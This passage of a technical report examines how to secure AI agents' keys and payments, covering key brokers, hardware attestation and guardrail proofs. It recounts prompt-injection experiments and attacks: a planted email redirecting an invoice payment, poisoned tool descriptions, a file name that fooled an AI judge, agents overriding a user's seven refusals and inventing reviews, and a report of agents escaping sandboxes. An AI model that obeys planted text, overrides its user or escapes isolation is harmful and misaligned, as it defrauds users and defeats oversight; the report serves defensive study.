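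On a Mac, many agents work on the user's own desktop and control the user's other apps. The finer permissions in macOS 27.3 help if the user lets the agent control the mail app but not the banking app or the system settings.

The wording of the prompt still matters, because a question like "Allow the agent to use your bank?" leaves out the account number, as the sample request in Kaul's post did.

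### Which program is asking?

Before signing a request, a key broker must verify that it comes from the agent and not from malicious code. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove this, a weakness Ganesan admits in the Agent Authenticator. They can usually identify the user, but malicious code from a tampered package runs as the same user as the agent.

A broker can check the code signature that a publisher attaches to a program. This works for an ordinary app, but many agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js or Python. For a Node.js script, the broker sees the signature of Node.js itself, which is the same for every other Node.js script on the computer. A code signature also covers only the program as its publisher released it, not the text the program has read since, so an agent misled by that text still passes the check.

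Ganesan's broker would accept requests only from processes it launched and their descendants. This would exclude a malicious program that started separately, but not an infected package that the agent installed, because the package's code runs as a descendant of the agent. Ganesan also concedes that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

macOS shows how easily these identities blur. It generally attributes a command-line program's requests to the app that launched it. A user who once gave the terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script has therefore also given it to any coding agent that runs in the terminal.

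Separate agent accounts are a better foundation, because the kernel records which account owns each process and can report this to the broker. Malicious code in the user's account could no longer pass for the agent. Code that the agent runs would still share its account, so the runtime should put tool calls in a further sandbox that has no connection to the broker.

### 1Password's local key broker

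Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, describes how a program such as 1Password could act as the key broker on a laptop. Culea calls the broker a local trust anchor, and presents the whole design as a direction for the industry that no company has fully built. It works in five steps:

1. When the user installs the broker, it creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave or TPM and registers the public key with an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens. This is called enrolment. If a company manages the laptop, the server has better evidence of which device it is dealing with. For a private laptop, the server grants narrower permissions and asks the user to confirm more often.
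2. The agent asks the broker for a credential. The broker has the operating system check the agent's code signature and publisher, and it repeats this check for every request.
3. If the check succeeds, the broker uses its device key to sign a credential that lasts ten minutes at most. The credential names the agent and its publisher. The agent cannot choose the publisher's name, because the broker takes it from the code signature.
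4. The user signs in with a passkey. The authorisation server receives proof of that login together with the agent's credential, and issues an access token that names both. The token must carry fewer rights than the user has.
5. Each tool call needs a further token, which lasts about 60 seconds and contains a hash of the declared purpose. The service checks both tokens before it acts.

The server trusts the broker because of the enrolled key, and the broker relies on the operating system's check of the code signature. The server therefore accepts the agent without examining it directly. The agent holds no long-lived key, and a separate gateway attaches the access tokens to requests, so the model never receives them.

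In the invoice example, the declared purpose might be "pay the supplier's invoice, 480 euros". If the planted email told the agent to forward the whole inbox, the mail service would refuse, because the agent would have no token for that purpose. But a payment to the account ending in 9052 would fit the declaration, unless the declaration included the account number. Culea acknowledges that the hash proves only what was declared, and that a permitted action can differ from what the user wanted.

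In Culea's sequence, the local agent's software records the purpose and calculates the hash. As with a mandate, it should do this before the model reads any mail, because otherwise only the authorisation server's policy would limit a misled agent.

1Password for Claude already includes part of the design. It asks the user to approve each request, checks the code signature of the connecting program, gives short-lived access and keeps a log. It does not yet include the token that names both user and agent, the separate token for each call or the fast revocation system, so websites cannot check who authorised a particular action.

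Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft but don't prevent it. Malicious code that runs as the same user can still copy an access token from memory, and Culea estimates that a stolen token is useful for about 15 minutes. A program could make many payments in that time. Giving the agent its own account would help, because ordinary programs in the user's account could not read the agent's memory.

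### The strength of the isolation

All these permissions depend on the operating system's kernel. Process isolation is fast because the agent and the user's other programs share a kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can let the agent escape its isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had left supposedly isolated environments in July. Microsoft had warned in June that language models were becoming better at escaping sandboxes.

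Running the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel isolates it more strongly. The hypervisor, a smaller program beneath that kernel, keeps the agent apart from the rest of the computer. Microsoft plans to add lightweight virtual machines, called micro-VMs, to MXC for riskier work. They need more memory and take longer to start than an ordinary process, but an agent that compromised its own kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor.

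Running an agent on a separate computer isolates it further. With Windows 365 for Agents, a company can run its agents on cloud PCs reserved for them. Microsoft says these agents never reuse or impersonate user credentials. An agent that takes over such a machine finds none of the user's personal files on it, and the company can discard the machine. The company still has to trust the cloud provider that runs the hypervisor.

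## The case for running agents in hardware that others can check

Moving an agent to a rented cloud computer keeps it away from the user's files, but the cloud operator could then replace the agent runtime with one that always pays the account ending in 9052. Software defences cannot prevent this, because the operator controls them too.

In this proposal, the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, and a user or a bank checks the hardware's attestation before handing over mail, passwords or a signing key. The main argument for attestation is that an altered agent that fails this check never gets the key, whereas a contract or an audit may lead to a penalty for a dishonest operator afterwards.

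Some developers have already impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, according to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025). People who dealt with those agents could not check whether a message came from the agent or from its developer.

A mathematical proof could show which computation produced an answer without requiring trust in hardware, but this method is far too slow for language models. Grigor and colleagues put the time at about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model. Trusted hardware, by contrast, usually slows an agent by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent.

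### From start-up to key release

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to trust the machine. In one of the document's examples, a bank refuses to transact with a system unless it knows that the system is in a good state.

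The evidence starts to accumulate when the machine starts. A protected register *R* begins at zero. Before each component runs, the previous one hashes it and adds the hash to the register:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *H*(component))

The firmware loads first, then the operating system, then the agent runtime. Before each component runs, the previous one records it by extending a register. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious component cannot remove its own entry. If an operator changes one line of the runtime, the register's final value changes.

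Suppose a bank will give an agent a payment key only if the agent's runtime is the published version. The exchange then goes like this:

1. From the published software, the verifier calculates the reference value, which is the value *R* should have on an unaltered machine.
2. The agent runtime creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a quote, *q* = Sign(*sk*(chip), *R* ‖ nonce ‖ *H*(*pk*(agent))).
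5. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker or cloud provider, confirms the nonce, and compares *R* with the reference value. It also rejects outdated firmware and machines with debugging switched on.
6. The verifier sends its result to the bank.
7. The bank encrypts the payment key with *pk*(agent), so that only the runtime it has checked can decrypt it.

The nonce stops an operator from saving a quote, replacing the software and presenting the old quote later. The agent's public key stops the operator from forwarding a genuine quote from a machine running unaltered software while receiving the payment key on another machine. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, MITRE's draft standard for attestation (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), ties the quote to the encrypted connection in the same way, so a client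 knows it is talking to the machine it checked.

If the operator has installed a runtime that always pays the account ending in 9052, the comparison in step 5 fails, so the bank withholds the key and the altered agent cannot sign a payment.

### A protected key and the program that uses it

A phone or laptop can often attest that a key is in secure hardware without attesting which program uses it. Ganesan uses four assurance levels to distinguish these two claims. The Agent Authenticator translates each manufacturer's evidence into one of these levels, so a bank does not have to understand every manufacturer's format.

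| Level | Where the key is | Can software on the machine copy it? | Does the hardware measure the agent's runtime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | Yes | No |
| AL1 | The platform's key store, without hardware isolation | A privileged program may be able to | No |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM or Secure Enclave | No | No |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | No | Yes |

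A laptop typically reaches AL2. If malicious code replaces the agent on the laptop, the key stays in the chip, but the bank still sees a valid AL2 attestation, whichever program requested the signature. At AL3, the key service releases the key only to a runtime with the expected measurement, and in the cloud each key lasts for one task. A service can set its own minimum, such as AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a package. The levels rank the evidence that a remote service receives, so a rented cloud machine can score higher than the user's own laptop.

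*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes identifying each agent by a checksum, which is cheaper than using special hardware. A small library in each agent process calculates the checksum, and the server that issues access tokens refuses a token if the checksum differs from a registered value. Goswami puts the added delay at under two milliseconds and reports that a Python prototype blocked every attack tried against it, but leaves the full measurements to a later paper.

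The weakness is that the library runs on the machine it checks. Goswami assumes that nobody can tamper with the library, which also sends a checksum of its own code. An operator who controls the machine could rewrite the library to report both expected values. The checksum is still useful against a colleague who quietly edits the agent's prompt, or against one agent that poses as another inside the same program. Goswami's design includes hardware attestation as an option for protection from the operator.

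### Proving that a safety check ran

Full attestation requires someone to know what the correct software looks like, but many developers want to keep their agents' prompts and code secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* by measuring only the part that matters to the user. Their example is a stranger's chatbot whose developer promises that a guardrail screens everything it does. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's answers or tool calls.

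The developer first loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent as secret data, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For each message *x* and answer *r*, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with *H*(*x*, *r*). The user can build the wrapper from its public code, calculate the expected measurement and check the signature without learning anything about the private agent.

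Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a cloud service for running code in isolation, and let people request proofs from a Telegram bot. They simulated three kinds of tampering, and the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed statement and all 100 to the answer.

Answering and checking took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed statement took another tenth of a second, and the user could verify it in about five milliseconds. The bigger drawback was the price of the server, which was 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, because the enclave has to hold the entire guardrail program and its operating system in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $7.50, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist, though hardly to a bank.

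An answer with a valid proof can still be unsafe, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for harmful answers that it lets through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to text prompts.

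Most of these problems come from asking a model to judge content. The same method would be stronger with a simple rule, such as "pay only saved accounts". Attestation could then support several of the other proposals. CaMeL's interpreter, or the code that inspects a mandate before the agent's key signs it, protects the user only if the company running the agent leaves it in place. A bank can confirm that the code is still there by checking an attestation quote, and a dishonest company could not remove the rule without losing access to the key.

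### When the model runs somewhere else

The agent in that experiment sent its prompts over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The hardware measured the code that called the model but not the model itself. Many agents work this way, so even a perfect quote often leaves out the component that chooses the actions.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), an IETF draft, defines standard fields for an agent's attestation, including a hash of the model's weights and a list of the services the agent may call. For a proprietary model that the agent reaches over the internet, the draft instead suggests an identifier that the verifier can match to a statement from the provider, so a verifier such as a bank has to trust the provider about which model ran.

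Grigor and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether the operator faithfully passed on what the model returned. In their system, VET, a public document lists the agent's model and tools and states how to verify each one. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity. For a model on someone else's server, they tested two ways of verifying its answers:

- A TEE proxy is a trusted execution environment that relays messages between the agent and the model, and signs what passed through. The proxy can read everything, including the access key for the model.
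- A Web Proof involves a second party, called a notary, which helps to set up the encrypted connection so that the operator cannot complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it. The operator can later reveal parts of the conversation and keep the access key hidden.

The table gives the average time per message in seconds, with a fixed message of 500 bytes and an answer of about one kilobyte.

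| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The proxy adds little delay. Grigor and colleagues say Web Proofs typically cause less than a threefold slowdown, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, and shortening the older parts would reduce it. For a trading agent, the researchers used the proxy for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds if the proxy handled the model too. Either delay would be acceptable for an invoice.

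If the model ordered a payment to the account ending in 4417 and the operator changed it to 9052, the operator would have no valid proof for the altered order. Under VET, an operator can still ask the model several times and submit only the preferred answer, or reuse an old proof, because nothing in the proofs shows that they are recent. VET also assumes that the model's provider behaves correctly.

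### Running the model in protected memory too

An operator with its own copy of a model can run it inside the protected boundary. This used to be impractical because large models run on graphics processors, which the older technologies did not cover. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor, extends the protection to its memory. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the H100 processed text 4% to 8% more slowly with the protection on, with a smaller slowdown when it handled many requests together.

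Verification becomes more complicated because the main processor and each graphics processor sign separate quotes. Spina and colleagues require the nonces in these quotes to come from the same values, so that an operator cannot combine a main processor from one machine with a graphics processor from another. A server with eight graphics processors needs eight reports, and if one fails, the whole machine fails verification. Model files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at start-up would be slow. The draft instead relies on encryption that detects any change to a file when the machine decrypts it.

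Omega, one of the more complete systems that Forough and colleagues survey, combines protected virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA's technology. It checks a written policy inside the protected area before each tool call. It also requires attestation from the tools themselves, because its developers found that an attacker could otherwise easily impersonate a tool server.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) brings the same idea to phones and other small devices. It puts the agent runtime, the model and third-party apps in separate protected virtual machines, which verify each other before they exchange data through protected memory. The device's operating system still allocates memory and processor time but cannot read the contents of these virtual machines. The software that enforces this separation has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 in the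 hypervisor that would otherwise have to be trusted.

Separating the parts added at most 5.15% to the total time of a query, compared with running them as ordinary processes. The measurements come from a prototype, because no commercial device had the Arm technology that AgenTEE needs. Abdollahi and colleagues used a small development board, two small models and nine queries, and each query took between about 98 seconds and eight minutes. The low overhead is encouraging, but it does not show how a capable agent would perform on a real phone.

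AgenTEE also mainly protects the companies involved. It keeps a model's weights and an agent's prompts secret from the phone's owner, and assumes the user trusts the phone's ordinary operating system. If malicious code controls that system, it can change the user's request before the protected agent receives it. To protect users as well, the phone would need a trusted way for them to enter requests and read replies.

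### Attested records of what the agent did

Quotes can also help after a disputed payment. An agent's signed log may show that the user authorised 480 euros to the supplier, but the agent's own software wrote the log. An operator who altered that software could produce a valid-looking record of an authorisation the user never gave.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes joining the two kinds of evidence. When the agent records an action, it hashes the outcome together with a fresh nonce and asks the TPM to include the hash in a signed quote. A court could then check the record and the state of the machine that produced it at the same time. Sokolov tried four cases:

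| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected software, fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement in the register | Contested |
| An old quote presented with a new nonce | Expired |
| A changed record presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The second case is the most useful in a dispute, because the log would look correct but the hardware evidence would show that the operator had run something else. However, the whole experiment was simulated, using a software imitation of a TPM, an invented record and a placeholder instead of a real model's hash. Sokolov presents it as a test of whether the pieces fit together and draws no conclusion about the security of real hardware.

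Even on a real chip, a court might not be able to reproduce the agent's decision. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may respond differently to the same email. The attestation quote would link the decision to that machine, but it would not show that the model would always produce it.

### Changes after start-up

Most systems measure software once, when it starts. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent runtime an hour later, the start-up measurement stays the same, and a new quote with a fresh nonce will still match the reference value.

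Spina and colleagues therefore propose repeating the checks while the machine runs, every 60 seconds by default. Software in the protected area would look for changes to the operating system's kernel, unexpected programs and unusual network connections. If a check fails, the organisation that relies on the machine can withdraw its keys. The bank would still need its own limits on payments made between checks.

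Agents are hard to monitor in this way because they often write new code and run it immediately. According to the draft itself, measurements of files may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while running. Like the operating system's permissions, monitoring covers a connection's destination but not its content.

An operator who controls the cloud may also be able to restore a protected virtual machine from an older snapshot, as Forough and colleagues point out. The code is unchanged and passes attestation, but the agent has lost its recent memory. If the agent kept the record of used mandates, it could use one twice, which is another reason for the bank to keep that record.

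Trusted hardware also cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off, for example to block a payment. The operator can still see when the agent is active and how much data it sends.

### Where the technology stands

The basic hardware is already in commercial use. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations used trusted execution environments in production and another 57% were testing them. Those figures cover all kinds of software, not just agents. For agents, Forough and colleagues conclude that several hardware components are ready for specific uses, but no established system yet combines them end to end. One missing piece is a standard way to attest a chain of agents that pass work to each other.

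MITRE's framework was still a public review draft in May 2026, with an open-source version planned. Under the framework, the company that runs an application can inspect hashes of its components and the results of the continuous checks. The end user gets only proof of the hardware and, optionally, a summary of whether the checks passed. The user can therefore reject a fake machine, but has to trust someone else's judgement of which software is acceptable.

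Publishing the software removes some of that dependence, as the Telegram bot shows, but few people will build a program from its source code to check a chatbot. Apple took a more practical approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers that attest to software listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. The check requires nothing from the user, but it runs on a phone that Apple also makes.

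### Known software can still do the wrong thing

A hash identifies a model's weights but does not show how the model will behave. If someone poisons the training data so that the model favours certain payees, the model still has a stable hash and passes every check. Forough and colleagues note that trusted hardware will run such a model faithfully. A bank could keep a list of models it has tested, and attestation would show that the agent uses one of them. The bank's confidence would then depend on how good the tests were.

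The planted email is harder to deal with, because it works even when the model and software are unaltered. Suppose the operator is honest, the agent runs at AL3, and the bank has verified the processor, the runtime and the weights. The agent reads the email claiming that the supplier has changed banks and orders a payment of 480 euros to the account ending in 9052. The attestation checks still pass, because the quote is genuine, the nonce is fresh and every measurement matches.

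The bank could ask for a hash of everything the agent had read, much as Jin and colleagues include a hash of the user's message. An investigator could then confirm that the planted email was among the agent's inputs. But the hash would not show that the account number in the email was false.

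## Does a valid signature show what the user wanted?

The order to pay the account ending in 9052 had a valid signature from a protected key, and genuine software had requested it. A hash of everything the agent had read would put the planted email on record, but by then the bank would have paid.

Sceptics of hardware-based control use cases like this to argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent doesn't need to steal the key, because the agent will request the signature through the normal channel. The user may be worse off than with a bearer token, because the bank can point to a signature made with the user's own key.

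Sambrook, in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, considers the main risk to be that an agent ends up attempting something its user never meant. In the invoice example, a valid signature can differ from the user's intention in several ways:

- The agent chose what to sign, and the planted email had misled it.
- The user signed something vague. "Pay the supplier's invoice" covers a payment to either account.
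- The user signed the exact account number but had copied it from the attacker's email.

The last failure, in which the user's own instruction contains the wrong number, can happen without any AI, so no check on the agent would help. Only outside information, such as the bank's record of who owns the account, could reveal the mistake. The experiments so far have mostly tested misled agents and vague instructions.

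### Five layers in front of a key store

Sambrook and Sovio tested the sceptics' argument directly. They put a key broker between an agent and a key store, then attacked the agent with the broker's checks on and off. The agent's job was to sign documents, which raises the same problem as signing payments. Their system has five layers:

1. Registration: only agents that the user has registered can contact the key store.
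2. Session: each conversation gets a short-lived token that contains the user's exact request. The broker stores the request before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent cannot change it later.
3. Fixed rules: ordinary code checks that the agent may use this tool and has not exceeded its quota, which was 15 signatures in the tests. If the user chose a document in advance, the code also checks that the agent has submitted that document.
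4. AI judge: a second language model compares the requested signature with the user's original request, and approves it, blocks it or reports that it is unsure.
5. Key store: the hardware signs without releasing the key.

The agent has tools for reading and signing files. It cannot access the tools for choosing a document in advance or approving a request, so planted text cannot make it approve its own requests.

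Sambrook and Sovio wrote their attacks using a standard template for planted instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. They combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios. Two of the goals were to make the agent sign a different document. The other two were to get an extra signature before the main task and to obtain the private key. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

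Without the checks, 26 of 144 attacks succeeded, or 18.1%. With all five layers, none of 144 did.

| Attacker's goal | Set-up without the checks | Successes without the checks | Successes with all five layers | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | Key store alone | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Comparison with the chosen document |
| Sign an extra document first | Key store alone | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | Comparison with the chosen document |
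| Reveal the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | No key file to read |

The 18.1% therefore combines two comparisons. In the attacks on the key store alone, the agent never obtained the key, but in 18 of 108 attempts it got a signature on something the user had not asked for, which supports the sceptics. The key thefts came from a set-up with no key store, so they support the case for hardware. Sambrook and Sovio ran the attacks on a software imitation of a key store, but that makes little difference here because a physical chip would have signed the same requests.

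### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 18.1% does not estimate how often an ordinary agent would fail, because Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow every instruction from users and tools. They did this so that any protection would come from the broker rather than the models' training. They also left a fourth model, Minimax-M27, out of the total because it followed the planted text in only 1 of 48 attempts. None of the models they used is among the strongest available in December 2026.

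The results also varied a lot between models. Qwen signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 attempts but never revealed the key. DeepSeek signed the wrong document once in 24 attempts and revealed the key in 6 of 12. gpt-oss-120b reached 14.6% in the main test and 21.7% in an earlier run through one hosting service.

Sambrook and Sovio give a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 25.1% for the attacks without the checks, and an upper limit of 2.6% with them. These figures treat the 144 attempts as independent, but they were not. All the models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so four runs of the same scenario tend to repeat each other, although hosted models still vary a little. Counting each group of four as one attempt would shrink the sample to 36, widen the interval to roughly 9% to 33%, and raise the upper limit to 9.6%.

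Fixing this would require more scenarios rather than more repetitions, because the 12 scenarios are variations on four goals. Adding scenarios would be cheap, since all the model runs in the study cost $3.79 in total.

### Choosing the document in advance

The zero for substituted documents does not really depend on the sample size, because it follows from how the broker works. Before the agent starts, trusted software computes a hash of the document the user has chosen:

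*h* = *H*(chosen document)

It gives *h* to the broker. When the agent later asks for a signature on a document *d*, the broker refuses unless *H*(*d*) equals *h*. The check takes less than a millisecond and uses no language model. Planted text cannot change *h*, even if it changes which document the agent submits.

The hash also protects against attacks hidden in tool descriptions. An agent reads a description of each tool before using it, and a hostile tool provider can plant instructions there. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such descriptions to make an agent sign the wrong document. Without the hash, gpt-oss-120b did so in 9 of 9 attempts, DeepSeek in 8 of 9, and Qwen in none. With the hash, no attack succeeded on any model.

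For the invoice, the user would fix the hash of an order to pay 480 euros to the account ending in 4417. The broker would then refuse an order to pay the account ending in 9052, however convincing the planted email was.

But the user needs to know the amount and the account number before the agent opens the mail, and looking them up is most of the work of paying the invoice. The broker also holds only one hash at a time, so sixty invoices would need sixty commitments, each followed by its signature. Sambrook and Sovio chose this limit because an unused hash from a batch could let an attacker substitute one document for another.

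The paper's own example, a coding agent, has the same limitation. If a developer has reviewed a change to the code and wants the agent only to apply it, the broker can store a hash of that change. If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the change does not exist yet, so there is nothing to hash. Developers mostly want coding agents for the second kind of job.

### An AI judge and a plausible file name

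The AI judge is meant for cases where no hash exists. It receives the user's request, the name of the tool, the key, the file's name and size, the beginning of its hash, and a note on whether the agent has read outside text. Sambrook and Sovio withheld the document and the agent's explanation so that planted text could not lead the judge to approve. However, the agent chooses the file name, and an attacker can influence that choice.

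The experiment tested the judge alone, with the other protections against substitution switched off. The user asked for a signature on contract.txt, and a poisoned tool description steered the agent towards another file. The table also includes results with a hash and with a person's approval for comparison. Each cell gives the number of successful attacks without the check and then with it.

| What the user specified | Attacker's file | Check | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
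|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact document | A different document | Hash | 9 of 9, then 0 of 9 | 8 of 9, then 0 of 9 |
| The file name | appendix_b.txt | AI judge | 27 of 30, then 0 of 30 | 27 of 30, then 0 of 30 |
| The file name | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | AI judge | 23 of 30, then 24 of 30 | 22 of 30, then 20 of 30 |
| No particular file | appendix_b.txt | AI judge | 19 of 30, then 20 of 30 | Not reported |
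| No particular file | appendix_b.txt | A person's approval | 26 of 30, then 0 of 30 | 30 of 30, then 0 of 30 |

The judge stopped every substitution when the attacker's file had an unrelated name. When the name looked like a later version of the contract, the judge approved the substitution in all 60 attempts. The attack succeeded in 44 of the 60, because the agent did not always follow the planted instruction. Without the judge, it succeeded in 45.

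The result comes from one small judge model and one well-chosen name, so it does not show that every AI judge would fail. A stronger judge that compared the two documents would probably notice some substitutions. But it would have to read text that an attacker may have written, which Sambrook and Sovio had good reason to avoid.

The invoice is even harder for a judge because the action is consistent with the request. The user asked the agent to pay 480 euros to the supplier, and the agent is about to pay 480 euros to an account that the supplier's email seems to give. A judge that could see earlier invoices might notice the new account number, but suppliers sometimes change banks, so even an excellent judge could only recommend that someone phone the supplier.

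An AI judge is also slow. When twenty agents shared one, each request took 23.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.17 seconds for the fixed rules alone. Sambrook and Sovio keep the judge only as a filter that can handle some obvious cases so people don't have to, and none of their security guarantees depends on it.

### Asking a person when nothing is fixed

If the user has not chosen a document, the broker holds the request and asks a person, even when the judge has approved it. In this part of the test, the judge approved all 264 signing requests, so only the rule about asking a person blocked any attacks.

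But no person took part. When the broker requested approval, it received no answer and treated the silence as a refusal. In the tests with harmless tasks, the software approved such requests automatically. All 20 harmless tasks that the agents attempted went through, which is reassuring about the fixed rules but is no evidence of how people would decide. The experiment shows that the broker reliably pauses and requests approval, but not whether a person would refuse a request to sign contract_v2_final_approved.txt, which the judge had not refused.

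The broker also prompts a person when the agent has fetched a web page, even if the hash matches. Reading a local file does not trigger this prompt, although a mailbox saved on the computer can contain text from strangers. The user can mark the session as risky beforehand but has to remember to do so. If the agent could write files, it could save a web page and read it back in a later session without triggering the prompt. The prototype avoids this by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but a coding agent needs one.

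### Two attacks on AP2

AP2 lets the user sign either a finished order or a set of limits. Two groups of researchers have attacked shopping agents that use AP2.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested each condition ten times. The task was always to buy basketball shoes for outdoor use. In the first attack, a dishonest merchant planted instructions in a product description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, and in none of the ten runs without an attack. In six of the attacked runs, the product clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

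This shows that a merchant can control the agent's recommendation. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking, and the user still had to approve an order, so the result does not show that users bought the wrong shoes. The signatures would have been valid either way, because they protect the order from changes after approval and the attack happened before approval.

In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data from the agent that handles payment details. The agent revealed another account's data in two of ten runs and made a partial attempt in three more. In one case it accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else without checking again. Ordinary code that restricts each session to one customer's account would have prevented this, but mandates could not have, because the attacker was not trying to buy anything.

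*Poisoned Mandates*, presented in 2026 at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports more serious failures. Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera, in *Poisoned Mandates*, also used a single product description, and followed its effects through the whole of AP2's reference implementation. An attacker needed only an ordinary merchant's account. They built five attacks of increasing severity:

- The agent presented the wrong product.
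- It overrode a user who had refused seven times.
- The planted text spread from agent to agent and got past eight points where a person should have confirmed, including a one-time password.
- The agent invented bad reviews of a competitor's product.
- One poisoned listing corrupted a separate purchase that the user made later.

According to Bhorpe and colleagues, every attack produced a valid signed payment mandate for a purchase the user had never approved. Their abstract doesn't give the number of attempts or the version of AP2.

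### What stood in for the trusted surface

How much these results count against AP2's signatures depends on what replaced the trusted surface, the part of AP2 that shows the user a mandate and obtains consent. AP2 now forbids using a language model as the trusted surface.

*Whispers of Wealth*, by Debi and colleagues, used the intent, cart and payment mandates of AP2 version 0.1. According to AP2's roadmap, that version concentrated on card purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 added purchases in the user's absence, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The paper therefore did not test signed limits for an absent user.

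Google's early sample for card purchases had no separate trusted surface. In the *Agent Payments Protocol Sample* instructions, the shopping agent prepares the payment mandate and asks the user to sign it in the chat. When the payment company requires a one-time password, the user types a fixed mock code, 123, to the same agent. Chiao (2025) reproduces the sample's prompts and message logs in *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)*. The language model writes the summary that the user confirms, the merchant authorisation field is empty, and the risk data are fake. When the shopping agent asks the wallet for a delivery address, it identifies the customer only by email address.

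Google's tutorial for the newer version (0.2), in which an agent buys cinema tickets, has a similar gap. *Secure Agent Commerce with AP2 and UCP* has the software ask for a yes or no before the purchase, after which the agent signs both mandates with a key stored on the same machine. According to a comment in the code, a production system would instead ask the user to approve on a trusted device.

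Stand-ins like these are normal in sample code, but they affect how to interpret the attacks. If the agent writes the confirmation as a chat message and also receives the reply, a misled agent can misdescribe the purchase or proceed without a reply. If the agent can also use the signing key, the mandate will be valid regardless of what the user wanted. This may explain how the attacks in *Poisoned Mandates* got past eight checkpoints.

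The two studies are therefore strong evidence against deploying the sample code unchanged, but weaker evidence against a system in which a bank's app shows the order and holds the key. The agent in such a system could still recommend the wrong shoes, but it could not sign for them after seven refusals.

### AP2's reply, tested on the invoice

AP2's designers do not claim to prevent these attacks on the model. Their security guidance says the signed limits ensure that the worst financial and logical effects are "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly.

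How useful that is depends on the limits. Suppose that the planted email has completely misled the agent, that the attacker can receive payments as a merchant, and that the payment companies enforce every limit correctly. The attacker's largest possible gain then depends on what the user signed:

| Limits in the mandate | Most the attacker can get |
|---|---|
| One payment of 480 euros to the account ending in 4417 | Nothing |
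| One payment of up to 500 euros to the supplier by name, with no account number | 500 euros, if the payment company accepts the account number from the agent |
| Payments of up to 500 euros to anyone, once a month, 6,000 euros in total | 500 euros a month until the user notices |
| Payments of up to 500 euros to anyone, at any time, 6,000 euros in total | 6,000 euros, possibly within a day |

AP2's reply is correct for every row, since the loss always has a maximum. The tight mandate protects the user completely. Under the loosest one, a 480-euro invoice can lead to a loss of 6,000 euros even though every signature is valid. The monthly limit also gives the user time to notice a strange payment on a bank statement and cancel the mandate.

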